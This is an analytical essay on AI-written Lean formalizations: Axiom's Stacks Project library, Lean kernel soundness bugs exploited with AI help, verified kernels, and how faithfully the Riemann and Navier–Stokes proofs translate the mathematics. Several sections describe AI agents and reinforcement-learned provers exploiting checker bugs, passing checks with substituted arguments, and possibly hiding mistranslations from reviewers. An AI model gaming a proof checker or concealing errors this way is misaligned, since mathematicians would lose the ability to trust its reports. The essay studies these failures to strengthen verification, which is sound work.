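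Line counts don't support Axiom's claim to have built the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics either. Axiom's own code for the finite simple groups, released the week before, is more than two and a half times as long as its Stacks Project code. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came out two weeks later, is also slightly longer. Axiom distinguishes its two projects by purpose. The code on finite simple groups leads up to a single theorem, while the Stacks Project consists of thousands of definitions and lemmas meant for use elsewhere. That distinction is fair, but it makes the claim depend on how reusable the code is, which line counts don't measure.

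The line count is a better measure of how much code there is to maintain. At an optimistic 1,000 lines a day and 250 days a year, one reviewer would need 64 years to bring 16 million lines up to Mathlib's standards. In practice a reviewer could replace a long proof with a short one, or decide that a chapter needs rewriting, but review on this scale will need a lot of people or a lot of help from AI.

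The library also has to keep up with new versions of Lean and Mathlib, which can break code that used to work. AXLE added Lean 4.29 in April and versions 4.30 and 4.31 by the start of July. The Stacks Project is also growing, with roughly 650 pages added since early in the pandemic, or about 100 a year. At 2,090 lines a page, that's another 200,000 lines of Lean every year. The agents could write that much in an afternoon, but a reviewer working at our optimistic rate would need most of a year to go through it.

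### Coverage and disclosure

Axiom announced a formalization of the "entire" Stacks Project, including the chapters on algebraic stacks. On the project site, though, some tags are green, meaning that Mathlib already had the result, and others are red, meaning that somebody judged them not applicable to Lean. Leaving out the green results was reasonable, since duplicating them would have made the library worse. Most of the red tags are probably harmless too, because a passage that only fixes notation may contain nothing to formalize. But there must be borderline cases, and the site's colour key has no information on who made the judgement or how.

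The site also lists exercises, examples and remarks that volunteers could still formalize, so "entire" means something like all the definitions and results that the book proves. Most mathematicians would accept that reading. Every theorem in the book has its own proof, so leaving out an exercise shouldn't create a gap in the other results.

It is harder to tell whether a particular lemma is completely covered. Several Lean declarations can carry the same tag, each for a different part of the passage, so a reader who finds the tag in the library still has to check that every claim in the lemma is there. The site makes this fairly easy by showing the Lean code for each tag and linking to the original passage. It also maps the dependencies in the Lean code and those in the book's citations, so a reader can see where the agents took a different route from the human authors. These differences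 aren't necessarily mistakes, but they are a sensible place to start looking for them.

Before formalizing one of the missing passages, a contributor must get a maintainer to approve a plan with the exact statement in words, the Lean statement they intend to prove and an outline of the proof. This is a good safeguard because it makes a person compare the words with the code early. But there are only four maintainers for 16 million lines, and they also review every change to either part of the library.

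Axiom hopes that people will "review, polish, build upon, use and adapt this code" and that Mathlib will eventually take in as much of it as is reasonable. The site leaves technical details to the GitHub repository. Anyone planning to rely on the library should check there for the licence, which determines what a company may do with the code, and for the required versions of Lean and Mathlib. They should also run Lean's `#print axioms` command on the theorems they care about. It lists every axiom a proof depends on, and any beyond Lean's three standard ones would need an explanation. Compiling the library would show how long a full check takes.

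Less is publicly known about how Axiom made the library. On 24 November, Axiom Math's publication list included a paper from the work on finite simple groups, but none on the Stacks formalization. Mehta's article gives no cost, running time or number of agents. A rival would want those figures before accepting Hong's challenge to "all the coding companies to work on formalization at this scale". They would also help mathematicians judge whether they could afford to formalize another field in the same way.

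An errata list would be useful too. While formalizing the finite simple groups, Axiom found many small errors in the published proofs and 34 departures from the literature that it considered noteworthy. That project's site has an errata page, but the Stacks library's site doesn't. Readers have been correcting the Stacks Project for two decades, so it may well contain fewer mistakes than journal articles from the 1970s. But it would be surprising if agents had turned 7,654 pages into code without finding any. A list would also help test Axiom's earlier claim that when a proof is hard to formalize, the human source is at fault.

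Neither de Jong nor the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib appear to have commented publicly on the Lean version. Woit's praise was for the book. The closest thing to an expert verdict is the October post by Avigad and colleagues, which predates the release. They wrote that a large, coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery if done well, but that they were "deeply concerned" by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible, since a poor job would probably do lasting damage.

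They also consider a poor formalization of known results worse than none. In a review of the post, *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Alonso (2026) explains that they would rather discard weak AI-written code and redo it properly, with plenty of help from AI, than clean it up. Axiom plans to have volunteers review the agents' code piece by piece, which is closer to cleaning up. But the maintainers don't have to keep a chapter that turns out badly, and if the agents can write a new one in an afternoon, replacing it may take less work than fixing it.

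## What a Lean check guarantees

Lean has already accepted every proof in Axiom's 16 million lines, though people may need years to review the code's style and usefulness. According to the correctness premise, Lean's acceptance makes the proofs correct, but that depends on what the proofs assume and whether the checker has bugs that an AI agent could exploit.

### From source code to the kernel

Two parts of Lean handle a proof. The elaborator reads what a person or an agent typed and turns it into a complete formal proof, called a proof term. It fills in whatever the author left out, such as which kind of number a plus sign is adding, and it runs any automatic procedures. The kernel then checks the term. Here is a proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

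```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The command `constructor` splits the goal into two parts, and the next two lines prove q and then p from the assumption `h`. The elaborator turns all this into one expression:

```lean
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The kernel checks the resulting expression, not the original commands. It determines that `h.right` proves q, `h.left` proves p, and `And.intro` combines them into a proof of "q and p". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a bug in `constructor` had put the halves in the wrong order, the expression would prove "p and q" instead, and the kernel would reject it. Some proofs need only a calculation. In an example from LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, the kernel confirms that 1 + 1 = 2 by evaluating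 both sides and comparing them.

The same protection covers every tactic, Lean's name for a proof command like `constructor` or `omega`. According to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, users can write their own tactics. An AI company can likewise generate proofs with a model that nobody understands, because only the kernel has to be right.

### Axioms and missing proofs

The kernel checks that a theorem follows from the axioms, so a reader also needs to know which axioms the proof used. On Reservoir, Lean's package index, the sample configuration for comparator permits the three standard ones:

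- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related things as the same thing. On a clock, for example, 1 and 13 are the same hour.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty, even if there is no rule for picking one.

Few mathematicians would object to any of these. But Lean lets anyone add another axiom in a single line:

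```lean
axiom convenient (a b : Nat) : a = b

theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := convenient 2 3

#print axioms two_eq_three
-- 'two_eq_three' depends on axioms: [convenient]
```

The first line adds an axiom that any two natural numbers are equal, and the kernel correctly confirms that 2 = 3 follows. So does every other statement, since a contradiction implies anything. The Lean FRO warns that Lean can't check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. But `#print axioms` reveals the extra axiom, even if it was declared in another file.

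Lean traces a `sorry` in the same way. It fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, and `sorryAx` then appears in the list for every theorem that relies on the gap. In a library as interconnected as the Stacks Project, one `sorry` in an early lemma about sheaves could leave thousands of later results unproved.

Some extra axioms are probably true but require more trust. The tactic `native_decide` settles a question by running compiled code instead of having the kernel do the calculation, and it adds an axiom that the code's result is correct. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, part of the AXLE documentation, explains how to permit such axioms by matching a pattern in their names, but advises against this for untrusted code because an attacker could give a malicious axiom a matching name.

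The axiom list is more informative than the check marks Lean's editor shows beside a finished theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that got the check marks because of a string-slicing bug outside the kernel. Its axiom list, however, included an extra axiom.

### Buzzard's questions

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* on the Xena blog to explain how to interpret that claim about a theorem. He disagrees both with people who think any paper with Lean code must be correct and with people who think a bug in Lean makes its checks worthless. He structures the post around four questions to ask about a Lean repository, especially one that an AI system wrote.

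Buzzard starts with faithfulness, which is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows all the numbers to be zero. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it would.

The next question is whether the code compiles, and checking this can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard put them in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete files, and soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Axiom's Stacks library is even longer, so very few mathematicians could compile it on their own computers.

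A repository can pass both tests and still not prove its headline theorem. It might state the theorem in one file and prove only an easier lemma in another, or leave a `sorry` in the middle. When the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library's development, vetted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine days after Buzzard's post, they went through a list that begins in the same way. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports four findings:

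1. The statement of the hypothesis is right.
2. The library compiles.
3. The code proves that statement.
4. The Lean proof is valid.

Comparator largely handles the last two, and it also rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists a correct kernel among the tool's assumptions, but the kernel was not correct in July 2026.

### The Collatz "disproof"

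The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains what went wrong.

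The bug concerned nested inductive types. Lean defines most kinds of data by listing the ways to build them. A family tree could be a person and a list of smaller family trees, so its definition mentions lists of trees. For such definitions, the kernel generates a simpler helper type and checks that. But some types have a parameter that none of their parts use. The helper left out such parameters, so the kernel never checked what the author had put there. An author could put an invalid expression there and get the kernel to accept a contradiction, and with it any theorem.

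Nobody could have triggered the bug by accident. Lean's elaborator does check the slot, so a normal file with the invalid expression would have produced an error. To reach the bug, Kumar's file had to include a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. Lean allows this kind of programming, called metaprogramming, because people use it to write new tactics.

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes for the fix, confirms that an attacker could exploit the bug even against someone who used comparator.

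More worryingly, the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the slot that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug meant it failed to verify one of the names in a certain kind of expression. The disproof put an expression of that kind in that slot.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested another explanation, that models had become good enough to find bugs like these.

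De Moura argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the AI-assisted attack needed two different bugs in two programs. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught it. But the attack did combine the two bugs, so the chance of both checkers failing together is higher than it would be if their failures were unrelated.

A second checker is not always independent of the first. Lean4lean, a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of its design. Carneiro is also proving lean4lean correct, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed an earlier soundness bug. The proof hadn't reached inductive types yet, and de Moura expects that finishing it would have revealed the Collatz bug.

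### Honest mistakes and deliberate tricks

Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, which may be designed to mislead. The kernel bugs of 2026 could let a proof of a false statement, such as 2 = 3, pass the check. They hardly matter for honest attempts, such as formalizing a lemma for Mathlib, because triggering them required code that nobody would write by accident.

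It is sensible to treat a large body of AI-written Lean as possibly malicious, even if everyone at the company is honest, because an AI agent can exploit a bug without intending to deceive anyone. Companies often train provers by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, so a trick that passes earns the same reward as a real proof. Slides by de Moura quote Terence Tao's warning that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors". The Lean FRO recommends always using comparator for possibly malicious proofs.

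The LessWrong forum post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* sets out a wager on whether a flawed proof of a significant result will pass comparator and hold up for at least 48 hours while experienced Lean users discuss it. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. Both sides agree that such an event would be a serious case of AI misalignment. The wager isn't far-fetched, since Kumar's disproof passed comparator and was public for three days before anyone reported the bug.

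The kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own, wherever they come from. De Moura calls the suggestion to prevent such attacks by restricting metaprogramming misguided, because an attacker could skip the elaborator by editing Lean's compiled files or changing the computer's memory while Lean runs. For the same reason, the safest way to check a suspicious proof is to export the finished proof terms and have a kernel check them in a separate process, where no code from the original files can run.

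### The August bug hunt

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean developers posted a fix within an hour. On 22 July they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) says that the earlier bug didn't affect comparator.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then offered the Lean FRO an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and it found more mistakes in the kernel. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Only two, including the Collatz bug, could get a false proof past comparator. Nanoda caught all the mistakes in this first batch from OpenAI.

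Selsam's next batch was worse. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three new ways to prove a contradiction:

- The kernel has a test for whether two expressions are equal. When the test answers yes it's right, but it sometimes misses expressions that really are equal. To save time, the kernel stored the yes answers and chained them together, so if A equalled B and B equalled C, it took A to equal C without comparing them. The answer to a question could then depend on which questions came before it, and a carefully ordered file could exploit that. Nanoda caught both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent built.
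- Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so it mustn't let anyone extract data from a proof, or two "equal" proofs could yield different numbers. When the kernel couldn't work out whether something was a proof, it assumed that it wasn't and allowed the extraction. Nanoda accepted this bogus proof too.
- Lean counts how many places in a program are using each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the counter past its limit and corrupt the object. Kernels that don't run on Lean's own runtime, such as nanoda, were safe.

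The bug about extracting data from proofs is the most troubling of the summer because both checkers accepted the same bogus proof. The Collatz attack needed a separate flaw in an out-of-date copy of nanoda. Cross-checking generally works because, as Hindustan Times explains, a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, but people who implement the same rules can make the same mistake. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the developers believe lean4lean didn't have this bug, which is a good argument for using more than two kernels.

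The same release dealt with a problem in GMP, an outside library that Lean uses for very large numbers. Old versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases, and the Lean FRO had been shipping one of those versions with its portable Linux releases.

Critics can fairly say that this is a lot of bugs for a program whose whole purpose is to be right. But a leading AI company used its models to look for bugs in the kernel, and the Lean developers fixed every bug they found within weeks. The developers also added checks to block whole families of similar attacks. It was much harder to get an invalid proof past the kernel at the end of August than in June, when fewer people were attacking it and nobody knew about these bugs.

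### Kernels with proofs of their own

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced on 15 October that Lean 4.35.0 comes with four extra kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, and the new con-leche and con-ron. A single command, `lake check --paranoid`, exports the proofs and checks them in a sandbox with these four and the official kernel. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

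Con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to the theorem, any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a world of sets in which all of them hold. A contradiction can't hold in any world, so con-leche can never accept one. If the theorem applies to the program as it runs, an attack like Kumar's is impossible.

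The proof has to assume a few things:

- The set theory that supplies the model is consistent. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system as strong as this can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians would have far bigger problems than Lean if it turned out to be false.
- The official kernel checked the consistency proof correctly. This is slightly circular, since bugs in the official kernel are the reason for wanting con-leche. For the circle to do any harm, Claude's proof would have to exploit a bug that everyone missed in August.
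- Lean's compiler and runtime carry out the program faithfully. The theorem is about con-leche's code, and a bug in the compiler could make the running program behave differently.

Breitner built con-ron to guard against compiler bugs, using AI to translate con-leche into Rust and a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs go through different compilers, which are very unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is about as well checked as anything in mathematics.

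Checking is still fast. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. That time covers only the checking of finished proof terms, not compiling the source code beforehand.

### Checking 17 million lines

De Moura was less confident about very large projects. He wrote that external kernels couldn't yet handle projects the size of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that one repository had already passed 50 million lines. Some people in the Lean community were proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

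Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis tested this five weeks later. Alpöge had worked on it for about six weeks, according to UA.News' *Organizations verify Riemann hypothesis proof using Claude AI*, and the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed it in a day. TASR reports that dozens of people independently compiled the library and got the same proof file. They then ran the checkers on the exported proof so that malicious code in the source files couldn't interfere.

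*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that all 175,187 modules (separate files of code) compiled without errors. Several independent kernels accepted the full export, and lean4lean passed every module. Two comparison tools confirmed that the five main theorems match their intended statements. The article also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check that included the axioms behind the theorems. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* adds that nanoda approved 1,484,729 declarations with no errors.

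On 22 November the official kernel was still rechecking the full export. This isn't a serious gap, because the official kernel also checks each proof during compilation. But the unfinished recheck suggests that checking time doesn't simply grow with the number of lines, since 17 million lines would take about eleven minutes at con-leche's speed on Mathlib.

The result is now very unlikely to be false. For it to be false, several separately written programs would have to share a flaw that survived the August bug hunt, or experts would have to have missed an error in the short list of statements they read. However, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still lists the problem as unsolved. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard also pointed out that establishing a theorem isn't the same as explaining why it's true.

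### Has anyone rechecked Axiom's library?

Axiom's library is slightly shorter than the Riemann proof, so people can evidently recheck code of its size, but nobody outside the company appears to have published a check of the library. Mehta describes the 16 million lines as computer-checked, which means Lean accepted them when Axiom ran it.

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and dozens of people were willing to devote a weekend and a large computer to testing its proof. The Stacks library, by contrast, contains theorems that mathematicians have believed for decades. It has no single headline result, so an outsider can't check it by writing down five statements and running comparator on them. They would have to recheck the whole export and list the axioms behind thousands of theorems. The version of Lean also matters. If Axiom compiled any of the library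 with a version older than 4.33.1, the kernel that accepted that part had the bugs that OpenAI's models found.

Rechecking proofs is useful even for theorems that everyone already accepts, because an agent can mistranslate a theorem into Lean and make it false. If the translation is correct, the theorem is still true even if the agent tricked the kernel into accepting it. If the translation is false, it has no valid proof, and the agent's repeated failures would normally alert someone to the mistake. An agent that found an exploit would hide the mistake and leave a false statement in the library for later agents to build on.

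There is no evidence that any of Axiom's agents did this. If the whole library passed `lake check --paranoid`, it would be very unlikely that any of them had. If that command can't handle so much code, the Riemann team's methods could serve the same purpose. Axiom could run the check itself and publish the log, as Sutherland did.

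## Whether the Lean code says what the mathematics says

Suppose every checker accepted all 16 million lines of Axiom's library. We would know that its theorems are true, but not that they are the theorems in the Stacks Project. That is the faithfulness premise, and the code can fail it in three ways:

- Definitions: Lean's definition of a scheme might pick out different objects from the book's.
- Statements: a Lean theorem might claim less than the book's theorem, or need an extra assumption.
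- Proofs: the Lean proof might reach the book's theorem by a different argument.

A mistake in a definition affects every statement that uses the definition, even one that matches the book word for word. Changing a proof matters much less, because the theorem stays the same.

### Definitions that nothing satisfies

Call a number a lonely prime if it is prime, even and greater than 2. There are no such numbers, since 2 divides every even number, but Lean accepts the definition anyway:

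```lean
import Mathlib

def LonelyPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := n.Prime ∧ Even n ∧ 2 < n

theorem no_lonely_prime (n : ℕ) : ¬ LonelyPrime n := by
  rintro ⟨hp, he, h2⟩
  rcases hp.eq_two_or_odd' with h | h
  · omega
  · exact (Nat.not_odd_iff_even.mpr he) h

theorem lonely_prime_eq_seven (n : ℕ) (h : LonelyPrime n) : n = 7 :=
  absurd h (no_lonely_prime n)
```

The first theorem is that lonely primes don't exist. The second is that every lonely prime equals 7, which is true because there are no lonely primes to be counterexamples. The same one-line proof would show that every lonely prime equals 8. Logicians call such claims vacuously true, and the kernel correctly accepts them.

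Nobody would write this definition by accident, but a definition in algebraic geometry can have half a dozen conditions. If an agent mistranslates one, the result may contradict another condition in a way that takes a page of reasoning to find. Theorems about all such objects then become easier to prove, so an agent trying to get its code accepted meets no difficulty that would reveal the mistake. The best protection is to prove that at least one object satisfies the definition, and Lean would reject any such proof for lonely primes.

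Mathlib's conventions create a subtler risk. A Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0. Its function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. "The smallest lonely prime", written with `sInf`, is therefore 0. Experienced users know these conventions and find them convenient because they can write an expression without first proving that it makes sense. But an agent can use them to skip a proof that the source text requires.

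Even careful people don't copy textbook definitions exactly. Chow (2025), in *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, argued on the Lean forum that there is no formal way to settle whether a formal definition expresses an informal concept, since one side of the comparison isn't formal. Kevin Buzzard replied that theorems about groups don't depend on how a particular system implements the definition of a group. James Hanson objected in the same discussion that Mathlib's quirks go beyond implementation. For instance, it treats groups and "additive groups" as separate structures, while a textbook would treat the difference as notation. Since we can't require a Lean definition to be a literal copy, a reasonable test is whether it has the same consequences as the textbook definition, apart from edge cases that users know about.

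The literature sometimes offers several definitions, and the value of a formalization depends on which one its authors choose. In *Formalization of QFT?*, Peter Woit discusses a Lean construction of a simple quantum field theory and points out that quantum field theory has no accepted definition. The team used five axioms from a book by Glimm and Jaffe. Woit thinks an older set of axioms would have made the proof almost too easy, and that the chosen definition doesn't apply to the theories that matter in fundamental physics. Axiom mostly avoids this problem because the Stacks Project had already settled on its definitions.

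### Two types of autoformalization

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, which could be called proof-finding, an AI system receives a theorem's statement, already translated correctly into Lean, along with a written proof, and has to produce a Lean proof of the statement. It succeeds if Lean accepts the result without a `sorry` or extra axioms. In the second, translation proper, the system receives a whole text and has to translate every definition, statement and proof into Lean without changing the meaning.

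They illustrate the difference with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this, which factorizes the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that the product can't be negative because neither factor is. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1.

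They asked the model to write the faulty argument as Lean code that compiles. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization. The model had succeeded at finding a proof, but a user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might think it had confirmed the original argument. A real translation would have failed at the factorization, which would have been useful to the user.

A correct proof can also change in translation. In another of their examples, the written argument showed that a certain sum over the entries of a symmetric matrix isn't negative by changing coordinates to make the matrix diagonal. ChatGPT skipped this step and observed that the sum is already a sum of squares. The resulting proof is arguably better, but it isn't the one ChatGPT was asked to translate.

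Both results arise because such systems draft a proof, run Lean, and revise the draft until Lean accepts it. If the written argument is wrong, no faithful version of it can pass, so the system has to find a different argument. Having an AI system translate the finished Lean proof back into English and compare it with the original is not enough, because someone has to check that translation too.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

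The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a flow that does. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and that the resulting paper is 166 pages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, formalizing and verifying the argument took another 17 hours.

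OpenAI describes the Lean code in its *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository as a formalization of the results in the Navier–Stokes paper and a companion paper on frictionless fluids. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the Navier–Stokes paper with the code and found two clear mismatches.

One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation Nφ = F on a torus, a flat square whose opposite edges are joined. Here F is known, N is a fixed combination of derivatives, and φ is the solution to be bounded in terms of F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code uses the first m + 5.

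To see where these numbers come from, write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k given by two whole numbers. Three things affect the size of the waves in the answer:

1. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4).
2. Solving the equation divides each wave by a number that can be as small as about 1/|k|, which costs one power of |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives of the solution costs m more powers.

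That leaves (m + 4) − 1 − m = 3 powers, so the waves shrink like 1/|k|³. In two dimensions the sum of these terms is finite for any power above 2, so the paper's estimate works. The agents that wrote the Lean code used a general lemma that needs a fourth power, so they had to assume one more derivative. The Lean estimate is weaker than the paper's, but F has derivatives of every order, so the extra one is available.

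The other mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions of the equations must be the same, the paper bounds a quantity involving the difference in their pressures. The bound depends on the size of the difference between their velocities. Lean's version also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and the paper's inequality doesn't follow directly from it. The proofs also differ at a point where the paper cites a theorem about certain operators, called Riesz transforms, and the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about them. One likely reason is that the agents couldn't cite the literature and found it easier to avoid the theorem than to formalize it. If so, a better library would have made a faithful translation easier, which supports Axiom's case.

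Bastounis and colleagues warn that there may be more mismatches, and think OpenAI's proof about frictionless fluids very likely has substantial ones too. They describe checking by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. But when they asked ChatGPT about each of the two passages, it identified the discrepancy in a little over three minutes, though telling it where to look and what they suspected made the task much easier. This still suggests that AI systems could do a first pass over a large library and leave the doubtful cases to people.

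### A limit on automatic translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about what no AI system can do. They imagine a textbook with an infinite list of polynomials. The textbook's author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

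The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has a solution, since x₁ can be n and x₂ can be 0, so there is no such n. An AI system could still define n with `sInf`. Lean would then set n to 0 and r to 1, and would accept the remark as a theorem about a number that doesn't meet the textbook's definition.

A perfect translator would have to notice this every time, so it would have to decide, for each polynomial on the list, whether n exists. The proof that it can't goes as follows:

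1. Polynomial equations can imitate computer programs. For any program, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. Nine unknowns are enough.
2. The number n in the textbook therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program stops on a given input. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable.
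4. Even a magic box that solved the halting problem wouldn't be enough. You could ask it about one input after another, but if the program stopped on all of them, you would never finish asking.

They make the question harder without limit by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of n. They sum this up by saying that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem.

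The theorem does less damage than it might seem to, because it is about a system that always gives an answer and is right about every polynomial on an infinite list. Any particular polynomial may be easy, as x₁ + x₂ − n was. A system can also report that the answer is unknown, or it can add the missing fact to the theorem as an assumption, so that the Lean version begins "if such an n exists". Human translators can't do any better. Programmers face the same kind of limit in the halting problem, and they routinely prove that particular programs stop.

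The theorem matters even less for the Stacks Project, whose rules require a proof of every theorem. An agent that finds an unproved existence claim there has found a mistake in the book, and can report it without solving an undecidable problem. The practical danger is that an agent keeps guessing until Lean accepts code that relies on a default value.

### What the mismatches leave standing

None of this casts doubt on OpenAI's main result. In *Slopocalypse*, the blog post that gave the October release its nickname, Woit wondered whether Lean's verification could be trusted for Navier–Stokes. It can be trusted for the theorem. The kernel checks only that the steps lead to the final statement, so a lemma inside a Lean proof doesn't have to match anything in a paper. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

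Because of them, the Lean code no longer certifies the paper itself. Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives has no machine-checked proof, so if a mathematician wants to use it, somebody has to referee those pages in the usual way. This matters because people learn techniques from papers and borrow lemmas from them. The writing makes the problem worse. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians seem to agree the result is correct, because of the Lean code, but that the paper isn't written for humans.

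Even the main theorems differ slightly between the paper and the repository. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* claims a flow that starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed while its energy stays bounded. The repository describes a weaker theorem for ordinary space, which states that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. That is enough to settle the prize problem, but a reader who needs the fluid to start from rest would need to check the code for that detail.

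Authors can prevent most of this confusion by listing what they have formalized. The algebra paper *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches its statements to Lean declarations. The table marks the main theorem "as stated" and notes where the Lean version of another theorem has a different kind of bound or lacks the last clause. The paper also lists the parts with no Lean proof, including all of Theorem D. Bastounis and colleagues would have had much less to discover if OpenAI's paper had included a table like this with a row for Lemma 8.6.

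### The question mathematicians meant

OpenAI's proof also set off a dispute about the statement it proves. The flow blows up because a precisely calculated outside force pushes on it, whereas most experts had been trying to find out whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the Clay problem settled but not the most important problem about the equations. Within days of the announcement, three mathematicians proved that the blowup disappears if the force is removed, so OpenAI's method can't be extended to the version without a force.

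Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem, from 2000, allows a solver to use a smooth force in an option labelled C, so this isn't a mistranslation. OpenAI mentioned the force in its announcement and claimed both option C and option D, the version for flows that repeat periodically in space. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that uses a force, defended it by arguing that every real fluid is subject to one. Howlett calls option C a loophole, and for most experts it probably was. But if the official text allows something its readers don't care about, the fault is in the text, and a faithful translation would preserve it.

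This matters less for a reference work. Algebraic geometers already use the Stacks Project's definitions, and readers have had two decades to object to them.

### From one theorem to a library

The faithfulness of a single theorem is fairly easy to check. *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026) comes with a challenge file, like the ones AGMAI asks labs to supply, which states the result using only Mathlib and one extra definition. That definition comes from a public collection of conjectures written in Lean. Strange definitions used only inside the proof are harmless. The same is true of Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has no conventional written version that the code could differ from.

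Every definition in a library matters, because other people and agents will use it directly. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it. More precisely, the later theorems would still be true but misleadingly named, as in the example with the altered definition of "even". An agent that relied on the names would reach false conclusions about the objects those names usually refer to.

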